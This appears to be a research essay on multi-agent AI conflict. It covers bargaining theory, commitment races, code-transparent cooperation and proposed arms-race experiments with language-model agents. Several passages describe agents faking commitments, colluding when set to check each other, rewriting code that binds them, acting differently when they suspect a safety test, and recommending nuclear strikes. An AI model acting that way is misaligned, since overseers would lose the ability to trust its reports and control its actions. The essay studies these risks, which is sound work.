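Two AI agents might understand each other better than an AI system and a human government would, but each could still hide what it knew. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a report for the Cooperative AI Foundation, argues that general progress in AI may not solve this problem, because the problem comes from incentives rather than a lack of skill. The report cites a 1983 theorem by Myerson and Satterthwaite, which shows that when a buyer and a seller each keep their own valuation private, and it is uncertain whether they should trade at all, no voluntary procedure can guarantee every worthwhile trade without a subsidy.

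A small example shows why. A seller values an item at either 0 or 80, and a buyer values it at either 10 or 90. Each knows only its own value, and all four combinations are equally likely. They should trade unless the seller's value is 80 and the buyer's is 10. If they always traded in the other three cases, their average combined gain would be (90 + 10 + 10 + 0) / 4 = 27.5.

But a buyer who values the item at 90 can pretend to value it at 10. It would then get the item only half the time, when the seller's value is 0, but would pay at most 10 for it on average. Pretending is therefore worth at least 0.5 × 80 = 40, so honesty must be worth at least 40 to this buyer too. Likewise, a seller who values the item at 0 could claim to value it at 80, so it must also expect at least 40 from honesty. Each of these types appears half the time, so the buyer and seller together must gain at least 20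 + 20 = 40 on average. The trades produce only 27.5, so no procedure can make honesty worthwhile and still complete all of them.

The loss can be small. For example, at a fixed price of 85, a buyer who values the item at 90 will trade with either seller, and the average gain is 25. But in a crisis, failing to reach a deal may mean war.

Agents that pursue their own gains more effectively may even reach fewer agreements. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) cites a 2017 experiment on negotiation with hidden preferences, in which an agent trained by reinforcement learning failed to reach agreement with humans more often than a model that imitated people did.

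### Committing too early

AI agents might be able to make promises that they can't later break. This would solve some commitment problems, but it would also make threats more credible. Hammond and colleagues give the example of ransomware, which would be more profitable if the attacker could guarantee to restore the victim's data after payment.

If a binding threat improves an agent's bargaining position, the agent has a reason to make it before its rival does. Clifton illustrates the resulting "commitment race" with the game of Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other. A driver who throws away the steering wheel gains 1 if the other swerves, and the other loses 1. If both throw away their wheels, each loses 10. When neither can see the other's choice, there is an equilibrium in which each driver throws away the wheel 10% of the time, so the chance of a crash is 1%.

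Transparency could make this race to commit safer or more dangerous. An agent that sees its rival preparing a commitment can respond before the commitment is made. But agents also have more reason to make commitments that their rivals can see, because a visible commitment is more likely to make a rival back down.

Clifton suggests that an agent could commit to carrying out its threat only if its rival rejects a particular split of the prize. Two agents that chose the same split would never carry out their threats, but small differences in how they calculated a fair split could still cause a disaster. *Boomerang*, a proposal on LessWrong, would impose a delay before any commitment became binding, after which each agent could confirm or withdraw its commitment based on what the others had done. This would help only if agents couldn't make binding commitments in some other way.

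Another idea in Clifton's agenda is a surrogate goal. An agent would make itself respond to threats against something it could harmlessly lose as it would to threats against what it really valued. If the surrogate was slightly easier to threaten, an attacker would target it instead, and carrying out the threat would do no real damage. But giving in might still leave the agent worse off, and the attacker would have to believe that the agent cared enough about the surrogate to give in.

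A binding commitment can also be a mistake. Hammond and colleagues point to Perimeter, a Soviet system designed to ensure a nuclear launch if the country's leaders were incapacitated, which would have left little chance to stop a launch triggered by a false alarm. Human oversight doesn't always prevent such errors. In Iraq in 2003, an automated American missile defence system shot down a British aircraft, killing both people on board. Its operators had a minute to override the system, but they trusted it.

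### When agents disagree about what is fair

Agents that have no secrets and both want a deal can still fail to agree if they have different standards of fairness. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) studies a repeated game with two possible agreements. One gives the first agent 4 and the second 1, while the other gives each agent 2. If the agents choose different agreements, both get nothing. The first agreement has the larger total, and the second is more equal. Choosing between them by coin toss gives the agents 3 and 1.5 on average, which maximises the product of their payoffs, another common standard of fairness.

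Agents that had trained together usually agreed. Separately trained agents did slightly worse if they followed the same standard of fairness, and much worse if they followed different ones. The agents knew each other's payoffs, so private information couldn't have caused the failures.

Stastny and colleagues then built agents that could switch standards when they noticed that a partner was using a different one. These agents failed to coordinate only if they had no standard in common. But a flexible agent ends up accepting a stubborn partner's standard, so developers have a reason to build stubborn agents. Better reasoning might help an agent recognise this kind of disagreement, but it can't determine which standard is right.

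### Agents that can read each other's code

Unlike states, software agents might be able to prove what they will do by letting others read their code. In 2004 Moshe Tennenholtz described a program that reads its opponent's code, cooperates if the two programs are identical and defects otherwise. If cooperating means ignoring the other side, two copies of this program get 3 each in the earlier table. A player that secretly submitted an attacking program instead would be attacked and get only 1, so neither player gains by cheating, even if they meet only once.

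This program is fragile because it would defect against an equally cooperative program with one extra space in its code. A more flexible program searches for a proof, up to a set length, that its opponent will cooperate with it, and cooperates if it finds one. When the length limit is high enough, two such programs cooperate with each other, and no opponent can exploit them.

Cooperation still isn't guaranteed. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, studied a prisoner's dilemma among eight programs, with mutual cooperation worth 2 to each side and mutual defection worth 0. When the programs could read each other fully, they were certain to cooperate in some equilibria and certain to defect in others, and one equilibrium was mixed, with an average payoff of 1.5. Letting each program learn more about its opponent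 increased both the amount of cooperation that could be stable and the amount that emerged in simulated evolution.

Agents built on the same model might cooperate without reading each other's code. Hammond and colleagues describe a controversial argument from decision theory in which each agent reasons that a sufficiently similar opponent will make the same choice, so cooperating is better than defecting. The argument helps less when the agents have different roles, since they may have no matching choices to make.

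### Disclosing secrets only to a trustworthy rival

Reading code could also help with private information. If agents can prove what they know, they will reveal some of that information without any special commitment. In the earlier trade, a buyer who valued the item at 10 would prove it to get a low price, so a buyer who refused to provide proof would reveal that it valued the item at 90.

But proving one's strength can be dangerous. DiGiovanni and Clifton give the example of a country that could avoid a war by letting its rival inspect its army, except that the inspection would also reveal a weak point. Suppose, for illustration, that the prize is worth 100, each side would lose 10 by fighting, and the country would win 80% of the time. War is then worth 70 on average to the country and 10 to its rival. The rival thinks the country is probably weak, so it offers only 20 of the 100.

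If an inspection allowed a surprise attack that reduced the country's payoff by 15, even a later offer of 80 would leave it with only 65, so it would refuse the inspection and fight. Developers face a similar problem if letting a rival test their best model would also show the rival how to copy or sabotage it.

DiGiovanni and Clifton solve this with conditional disclosure. The country's software would reveal its secrets only to a rival whose software was committed to accepting an 80–20 split and leaving the weak point alone. Each side would then get 10 more than it could expect from war. DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that such commitments can sustain any achievable outcome that gives each party at least what it could secure if the others punished it for refusing. This includes efficient outcomes that the Myerson-Satterthwaite theorem would normally rule out, because the parties can no longer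 lie about their values.

They also design programs that can do this without being identical. Each program simulates the other and cooperates if the simulation does. To stop the simulations from continuing forever, it also cooperates unconditionally with a small probability ε. If *u* is the largest payoff in the game, a cheat can gain at most

*u*((1 − ε)⁻² − 1)

When ε is 1%, this is about 2% of the largest payoff. A smaller ε leaves less to exploit but requires longer simulations. Even at 1%, two copies would need to simulate each other through about 10,000 levels on average before the simulations stopped.

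### Could current systems do this?

DiGiovanni and Clifton wrote in 2023 that neither AI systems nor human institutions had the transparency and commitment abilities their result requires. Some of the necessary skills have improved since then. In a 2013 tournament described in *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (2026), analysing an opponent's code worked so badly that the top programs didn't use it. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025), the best language models scored above 85% on a test of strategic reasoning about code. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) uses language models to interpret an opponent's code instead of formal proofs, which can take far too long to find.

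An accuracy of 85% might be good enough for routine trades but not for deciding whether to disarm. Language models are much harder to read than the short programs in these games, because their behaviour depends on billions of learned numbers. DiGiovanni and Clifton doubt that separately trained agents could understand each other's commitments unless their developers coordinated. An agent could instead disclose its written reasoning, but this may not reveal what caused its choices. Chupilkin gave the same warning about agents in simulated crises.

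An agent also has to prove that the code it shows controls its actions. Clifton illustrates this with two robots that each press a button to cooperate or defect. A robot could display a cooperative program and then press the defect button. Simple commitments are easier to verify. For example, two agents could deposit money in a smart contract, a program that automatically pays out when agreed conditions are met. But a smart contract can't easily confirm that a developer has stopped a secret training run.

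Sharing code can reveal secrets that an agent wants to disclose only under certain conditions. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest putting copies of both agents in a secure box, where they could inspect each other but report only what both agents' commitments allowed. If a copy tried to leak anything else, the box would delete its contents. Rival developers would have to trust the box and use compatible systems. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) also warns that revealing strategies or source code may be impractical.

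Even if the agents disclosed everything to each other, they would still have to choose among many stable outcomes, and disagreements about fairness could lead to conflict. Their commitments would also have to survive retraining and self-modification. Otherwise, an agent that became stronger could replace the code that bound it.

Humans have no source code to show, so these methods would reassure an AI system about people only if people handed decisions to software the system could inspect. The methods could also leave humans worse off. Duclaux and colleagues warn that AI agents that can inspect one another may collude when developers rely on them to check each other's work, and suggest that developers limit how much the agents can learn about each other.

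## How could one test whether the patterns carry over?

The most direct test would be to have language-model agents play a game that people have already played, and to vary the same condition for the agents as for the people. None of the simulations described so far does this for hidden strength, but the experiment would be inexpensive. Developers are harder to test, because researchers can't tell some companies what their rivals can do and withhold that information from others. Researchers have to combine role-playing exercises, surveys and records of real decisions instead.

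### Which conditions have researchers compared?

In this table, a condition counts as tested only if researchers compared games that had it with similar games that didn't.

| Condition | In people | In language models | Tested in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible or hidden strength | Abbink and colleagues, arms race game | No: Payne always shows forces, Ricci always hides some | People |
| Balance of strength | Arms race game, Virginia bargaining game | Only who was winning, not who was armed | People |
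| Trade | Arms race game | No | People |
| Shifting power | Quek, and Abbink and colleagues | No | People |
| Known or unknown end | Not in these conflict games | Chupilkin | Language models |
| Communication | Abbink and colleagues, *Preventive Wars* | Chupilkin | Both |
| Trade while strength is hidden | No | No | Neither |

Communication is the only condition that researchers have varied for both people and AI agents. Talking reduced fighting in both cases, but comparing the sizes of the effects would mean little because the games were very different. People bargained with a rival whose power was growing, while the agents chose between attacking and doing nothing.

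Chupilkin suggests running similar experiments with language models on asymmetric information, shifting power and economic interdependence. Hidden strength is a good place to start because it had a large effect on people in a game with simple rules.

### The arms race game with agents

Two agents, each run in a separate conversation, would play Abbink and colleagues' game with the same rounds, prices and penalties as the students. In each round, they would decide whether to buy a weapon and whether to strike. Each would start with $5, enough to buy a weapon in the first round. The students earned their money by choosing between lotteries, but Abbink and colleagues regard the way players earn as inessential, so the agents could receive random payments in the same range instead.

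The instructions would keep the original neutral wording. At the start of every round, the program would show each agent both arsenals in the visible version and only its own in the hidden version. The main outcome would be whether either agent strikes. The researchers would also record how much each agent spends, when the first strike occurs and whether the attacker was ahead.

Agents should have to pass a quiz on the rules before playing. The original experimenters spent an average of 25 minutes per session making sure students understood the game, because players cannot undo an early mistake. Agents may find the hidden version especially confusing. In Ricci's war game, 58% of illegal actions involved errors about the hidden board or the state of the game.

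Students played for money they could keep, whereas an agent gets its goal from its instructions and training. An experimenter could give half the pairs of agents only the students' instructions, and also tell the other half to earn as much as possible. If only the second group behaved like people, the similarity would depend on a goal the experimenter supplied.

Two copies of one model might both buy a weapon every round, so their arsenals would stay equal throughout the game. Hiding the arsenals would then change nothing, even if the agents would have attacked a weaker rival. To avoid this, researchers should also pair different models and add games in which the program gives a randomly chosen agent an extra weapon halfway through.

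Two further versions would test why agents strike. In the one-sided version, only one agent can strike, so fear of its rival can't explain an attack. In the cheap-failure version, a failed strike costs the attacker only the $1.50 fee. The attacker in the earlier example, who sees a 30% chance of failure, would then be justified in striking once the risk of being struck reached about 7.5%, rather than about 35%, so secrecy should restrain agents much less.

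| Standard | Result that would support it | Result that would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Same direction | Agents strike less often when arsenals are hidden | They strike more often, or a large experiment finds almost no difference |
| Similar size | The effect of hiding arsenals is within 15 percentage points of the effect on people | It is clearly more than 15 points larger or smaller |
| Same cause | Strikes nearly disappear in the one-sided version, and secrecy matters less when failure is cheap | Agents often strike a harmless rival, or respond to secrecy in the same way when failure is cheap |

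The 15-point margin is a judgement, so researchers should set it before they see any results. An experiment too small to rule out either verdict would be inconclusive.

### How many games are enough?

Suppose hiding weapons lowers the agents' strike rate as much as it lowered the students', from 44.8% to 10.3%. Call these rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, and their average *p*. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, the number of pairs needed in each version is

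*n* = (1.96√(2*p*(1 − *p*)) + 0.84√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)))² / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

The numerator is then about 2.99 and the denominator is 0.119, so *n* is about 25. A more cautious test designed for small samples needs about 31. If hiding weapons lowered the strike rate by only half as much, from 27.6% to 10.3%, the experiment would need about 80 pairs per version. Even 80 pairs would take little compute, since 25 pairs per version require at most 1,300 turns from the agents.

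Those numbers are enough to test the direction of the effect but not its size. The difference among students was 34.5 points, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly 13 to 56, and more games between agents can't make the human figure more precise. If the two effects were equal, showing that they were within 15 points of each other would take about 260 pairs in each version, for people as well as agents. The human games would need more than 1,000 people and cost about AU$33,000 in payments, at the original average of AU$31.50 each.

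The calculation also assumes that the pairs are independent. Running one model 25 times on the same prompt can show how that model responds to that prompt, but it is weak evidence about AI agents in general, just as interviewing one person 25 times is weak evidence about people in general. At a temperature close to zero, the runs may be almost identical.

Chupilkin's baseline games illustrate the problem. There were 80 of them, but one model never fought and another fought in 95% of its games. If *m* is the number of games per model and ρ is the correlation between games played by the same model, *N* games are worth about

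*N* / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ)

independent ones. Here *N* is 80, *m* is 20 and ρ works out to about 0.69, so the 80 games are worth about six. Comparing visible and hidden versions within each model is more efficient, because a model's general aggressiveness affects both. But models may also differ in how they respond to secrecy.

Each model should play at least 25 pairs per version, and the researchers should then treat each model, not each game, as one observation. If secrecy had no consistent effect, six independent models would all change in the same direction only about 3% of the time. Six models from the same developer would be weaker evidence, because they probably share data and training methods.

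### Mistakes or different aims?

An agent that strikes often may be making mistakes, or it may want something other than money. Quantal response equilibrium can help distinguish these. Its formula relates the probability of striking, *p*, to the payoffs from striking (*F*) and holding back (*R*). Researchers could add a term *s* for the value, in dollars, that the agent's choices imply it places on striking itself:

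ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = λ(*F* − *R* + *s*)

They could estimate λ and *s* from single decisions about whether to strike a harmless player. Fear plays no part in these decisions, so *F* − *R* is just the fee or bonus for striking. The table gives the strike rates of two imaginary agents.

| Agent | $3 fee | $1 fee | No fee | $1 bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Makes many mistakes (λ = 1, *s* = 0) | 5% | 27% | 50% | 73% |
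| Values striking (λ = 3, *s* = $0.67) | 0.1% | 27% | 88% | 99% |

A researcher who tried only the $1 fee couldn't tell these agents apart, but one who tried several fees could. The error-prone agent strikes half the time when striking is free, while the other strikes half the time when the fee is $0.67. The fee at which an agent strikes half the time therefore measures its aim, and how sharply its choices change around that fee measures its error rate. Lowering the temperature should make the change sharper without shifting that fee, at least for a model that answers without reasoning at length.

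In the full game, the value of striking also depends on how likely the rival is to strike. Quantal response equilibrium assumes that players judge this correctly on average. If agents strike much more often than their estimated λ and *s* predict, they may be overestimating the danger. The researchers could check by asking some agents, before each decision, how likely the rival is to strike. They shouldn't ask every agent, because the question might make agents more afraid.

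People would need to make the same single decisions, since the original experiment never varied the fee. Abbink and de Haan found that people strike from fear, not spite, which suggests that people's *s* would be close to zero. Agents with a large *s* might strike as often as people in both versions of the arms race game, but for a different reason.

### Does a model give the same answer twice?

Jensen and colleagues measured how reliable models' answers are in the Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark. They turned 151 scenarios into 9,514 prompts by varying the countries and wording, then gave each prompt to eight models five times, which produced about 380,000 responses. All five runs agreed on only 43% of the escalation prompts, and this share ranged from 25% for DeepSeek to 72% for Gemini. On 24% of these prompts, a model chose a nuclear threat or attack in some runs and a non-nuclear option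 in others.

The 43% figure is low partly because it requires all five answers to match. A model that gave its most common answer 85% of the time on every prompt would give five matching answers on only about 44% of prompts. It would give at least four matching answers on 84% of prompts, but the actual figure was 67%. This suggests that models give the same answer almost every time on some prompts and are closely split between answers on others.

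Researchers can still compare strike rates when a model gives different answers to the same prompt, as long as there are enough runs. The inconsistency is a bigger problem for studies that run each case once. In the benchmark, 78% of DeepSeek's nuclear choices came from prompts on which its five answers included both nuclear and non-nuclear options. A researcher who asked each question once could mistake many of these choices for settled preferences.

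Jensen and colleagues also randomised the order of the options in every run. Order had little effect on escalation answers, but Llama chose the second of two options in 65% of its arms-control answers. In the arms race game, an agent that favoured the second option could look aggressive because the prompt listed "strike" second.

Gemini was the most consistent model on escalation and also chose nuclear use most often, so a consistent model isn't necessarily a peaceful one. Restraint in one kind of decision also doesn't imply restraint in another. Claude was among the least forceful models on escalation, but it refused to cooperate on arms control more often than five of the other seven. An agent's behaviour in the arms race game would therefore be poor evidence of how it would negotiate a treaty.

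Fixed options can also hide what a model would prefer to do. When the researchers added "None of the above" to a sample of arms-control questions, models chose it in 14 of 24 answers and proposed conditional cooperation in all 14. The arms race game allows some conditional cooperation, since an agent can hold back as long as its rival does. The benchmark has no human answers for comparison, so it measures how reliable models are, but not whether human patterns carry over to them.

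### When the wording matters more than the experiment

*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* shows that wording can easily change a model's decision. The models advised a country called Alpha, which could win immediately by launching a nuclear weapon at a rival that could not retaliate. Each model made the decision 30 times for every combination of language and scenario.

In one scenario, Alpha was already winning and didn't need to launch. Claude Sonnet 4.6 still launched in 40% of runs in English, but never in Japanese. Gemini Pro 3.1 launched in 53% of runs in English and 13% in Japanese. Five other models, including GPT-5.2, launched in most runs in every language.

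A further experiment with Sonnet used the same scenario but added an instruction to do all analysis in either English or Japanese. These were the launch rates:

| | Analysis in English | Analysis in Japanese |
|---|---|---|
| English prompt | 93% | 37% |
| Japanese prompt | 80% | 7% |

The language of the analysis mattered more than the language of the prompt. Both figures in the top row come from the same English prompt, so a faulty translation can't explain the difference between them.

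But the instruction itself also had a large effect. Sonnet's launch rate in English was 40% without it and 93% with it, even though the instruction only told the model to analyse the problem in the language it was already using. That 53-percentage-point difference is larger than the effect of hiding weapons on the students' behaviour.

An instruction that appears in both the visible and hidden games could push the strike rate so close to 0% or 100% that secrecy could hardly change it, although the instruction wouldn't by itself bias the comparison. Researchers should therefore run both versions of the arms race game in several languages and wordings. If secrecy reduced strikes in some languages or wordings and increased them in others, the experiment wouldn't support even the weakest standard of carry-over.

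### Agents that recognise the game

Several of the models, particularly Sonnet, refused to answer when the researcher asked directly whether to launch a nuclear strike, but answered when the same decision was part of an academic game. An agent that recognises a game might attack more readily because nobody will get hurt, or hold back because it suspects a safety test. To check, researchers could rewrite the arms race as a dispute between two software agents that share a computing budget and can shut each other down. If secrecy had a different effect there, the original result would depend on the agents seeing the situation as a game.

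Agents may also remember published results. Abbink and colleagues' working paper has been online since 2019, and its abstract states that hidden weapons strengthen deterrence. Payne thinks models' strategic reasoning probably comes partly from the strategic literature in their training data. An agent might therefore hold back when capabilities are hidden because it had read that people do.

Researchers could ask a model in a separate conversation to identify the game and predict the result, but a model may have learned from a study it can't name. The version in which a failed strike carries only a small penalty is a better test. An agent that works out the consequences should strike more readily there, while one that repeats the published result would stay just as peaceful.

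This kind of knowledge is useful for some purposes. *Playing the Adversary* (Wolfe, 2026) examines whether an AI system can act as a realistic opponent in a wargame about a NATO crisis in the Arctic. An AI playing a state should draw on what people have written about states. A deployed agent would bring the same knowledge to a real crisis, so a remembered pattern might still predict its behaviour in familiar situations. The pattern would be a poor predictor in unfamiliar situations, where the agent has no published answer to follow.

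The rules of a game can also create a misleading result. Ricci withdrew an early claim that deterrence had failed between models after concluding that the rules of the war game largely explained the pattern. He proposes warning players of an incoming launch to see whether they would then retaliate. The arms race game could similarly add an inspection that sometimes gives the wrong answer. *Experimenting with the Arms Race* (Pilisuk, 1984) provides a precedent for inspections with human players, who could ask to inspect each other's arms and could refuse such requests.

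### Role-playing an AI race

Role-playing exercises let researchers watch groups of people handle a crisis that hasn't happened. In Intelligence Rising, for example, participants play states such as the United States and China and developers such as Microsoft and Baidu. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of a RAND exercise in which participants advise the US president. They first learn that China has begun a $200 billion programme to build AGI within 12 months. Then an American company says it has reached AGI and asks the government for support.

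Participants had to judge whether these claims were true, much as real governments would. Those who thought the first country to build AGI would gain a lasting advantage recommended more aggressive responses. Those more worried about safety were willing to give up some of the American lead to reach an understanding with China.

These discussions can help identify which beliefs matter, and they include the arguments between colleagues that student experiments leave out. But participants arrived with their own beliefs, so the exercise can't show that a belief in first-mover advantage caused the aggressive advice. People who already favoured confrontation might have been more willing to believe that being first was decisive.

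Researchers could test whether uncertainty affects what groups recommend by giving some groups a confident estimate of China's progress and telling others that nobody knows. But members of a group influence one another, so each group counts as one observation. With three groups of each kind, a perfect split, in which every group of one kind recommended sabotage and no group of the other kind did, would have a 10% probability of arising by chance. With four of each kind, the probability would be just under 3%.

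Researchers can recruit officials for such tests. For *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (2026), Shamir, van Soest and colleagues ran one exercise each in Germany, the Netherlands and France, with 15 to 20 senior officials at each. These exercises were about the misuse of AI for cyberattacks, not a race. Officials in any exercise know that their decisions won't start a war or get them fired, which might make them bolder than they would be in a real crisis.

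### Survey experiments on officials

A survey experiment randomly assigns people different versions of a scenario and compares their answers. Each person answers alone, so 60 officials provide 60 observations instead of the three or four they might provide in groups. For example, half could read that a rival's project is as advanced as their own, and the other half could read that its progress is unknown. Everyone would then be asked whether they would shorten safety testing, offer talks or approve sabotage.

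The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI and the Future of National Security* (2026) shows that a sample of this kind is feasible. It reports the opinions of 111 national security professionals and argues that decision-makers' beliefs about AI's capabilities matter as much as the capabilities themselves. With two groups of about 55 such people, researchers could reliably detect a difference of about 26 percentage points in how many approved sabotage. That would be enough to detect an effect as large as the one among students in the arms race game, but not to reliably detect one half that size.

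Very small experiments aren't much use for testing whether the patterns carry over. *Mikko's Shortform* describes two online experiments in the United States, with 39 and 40 participants. In one, participants played a president deciding whether to attack China after an AI breakthrough. Neither experiment significantly changed attitudes towards international cooperation. But with about 20 people in each group, the experiments were likely to detect only a very large effect.

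Researchers could survey the public instead. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023) tested how 9,000 adults in nine countries used AI advice in a military task. It argues that the public is often a good proxy for elites, and that elites don't yet have the decades of experience with AI that would make them decide differently. Guntermann and Lenz report some support for this in *Replication of "Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior" by Joshua Kertzer*. In Kertzer's analysis of parallel experiments on political elites and ordinary citizens, the effects differed significantly in only 19 of 162 comparisons.

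This is encouraging, but a comparison with few elites could easily miss a real difference. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* also tested aircraft identification, which relatively junior personnel do. Ordinary citizens may be a worse guide to how a head of government would respond to a rival's superintelligence project. Even a survey of heads of government would only record what they said they would do, before any adviser had argued with them.

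### Records of real decisions

Studying dated records is the only one of these methods that shows what developers do when their own money and reputation are at stake. For each major release by a rival, researchers could record whether a company brought forward its next model, shortened its safety tests or moved staff. They could then compare these changes with those in similar periods without a rival's release.

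Public release dates alone can't show whether one company was responding to another. Two companies may release models in the same week because both received new chips at the same time, or because one heard about the other's plans and hurried to release first. In the second case, the response comes before the release that prompted it. Surprise releases reduce this problem because rivals can't prepare for them. DeepSeek's R1, which surprised senior American officials, might be a good case if internal records show that it surprised other companies too.

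The best records would be companies' internal schedules from before and after a surprise. Suppose a company plans six weeks of safety testing, then cuts it to three a few days after learning of a rival's new model. If its unrelated projects keep to their schedules, the rival's release is the most likely explanation. A trusted auditor could collect such records from several companies and publish only the changes in testing time.

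Even complete records would cover only a few companies and a few surprises, and only competition in ordinary times. If a company cut its testing by three weeks to match a competitor, that would be evidence about racing, but it would reveal very little about whether the company's government would sabotage a foreign project.
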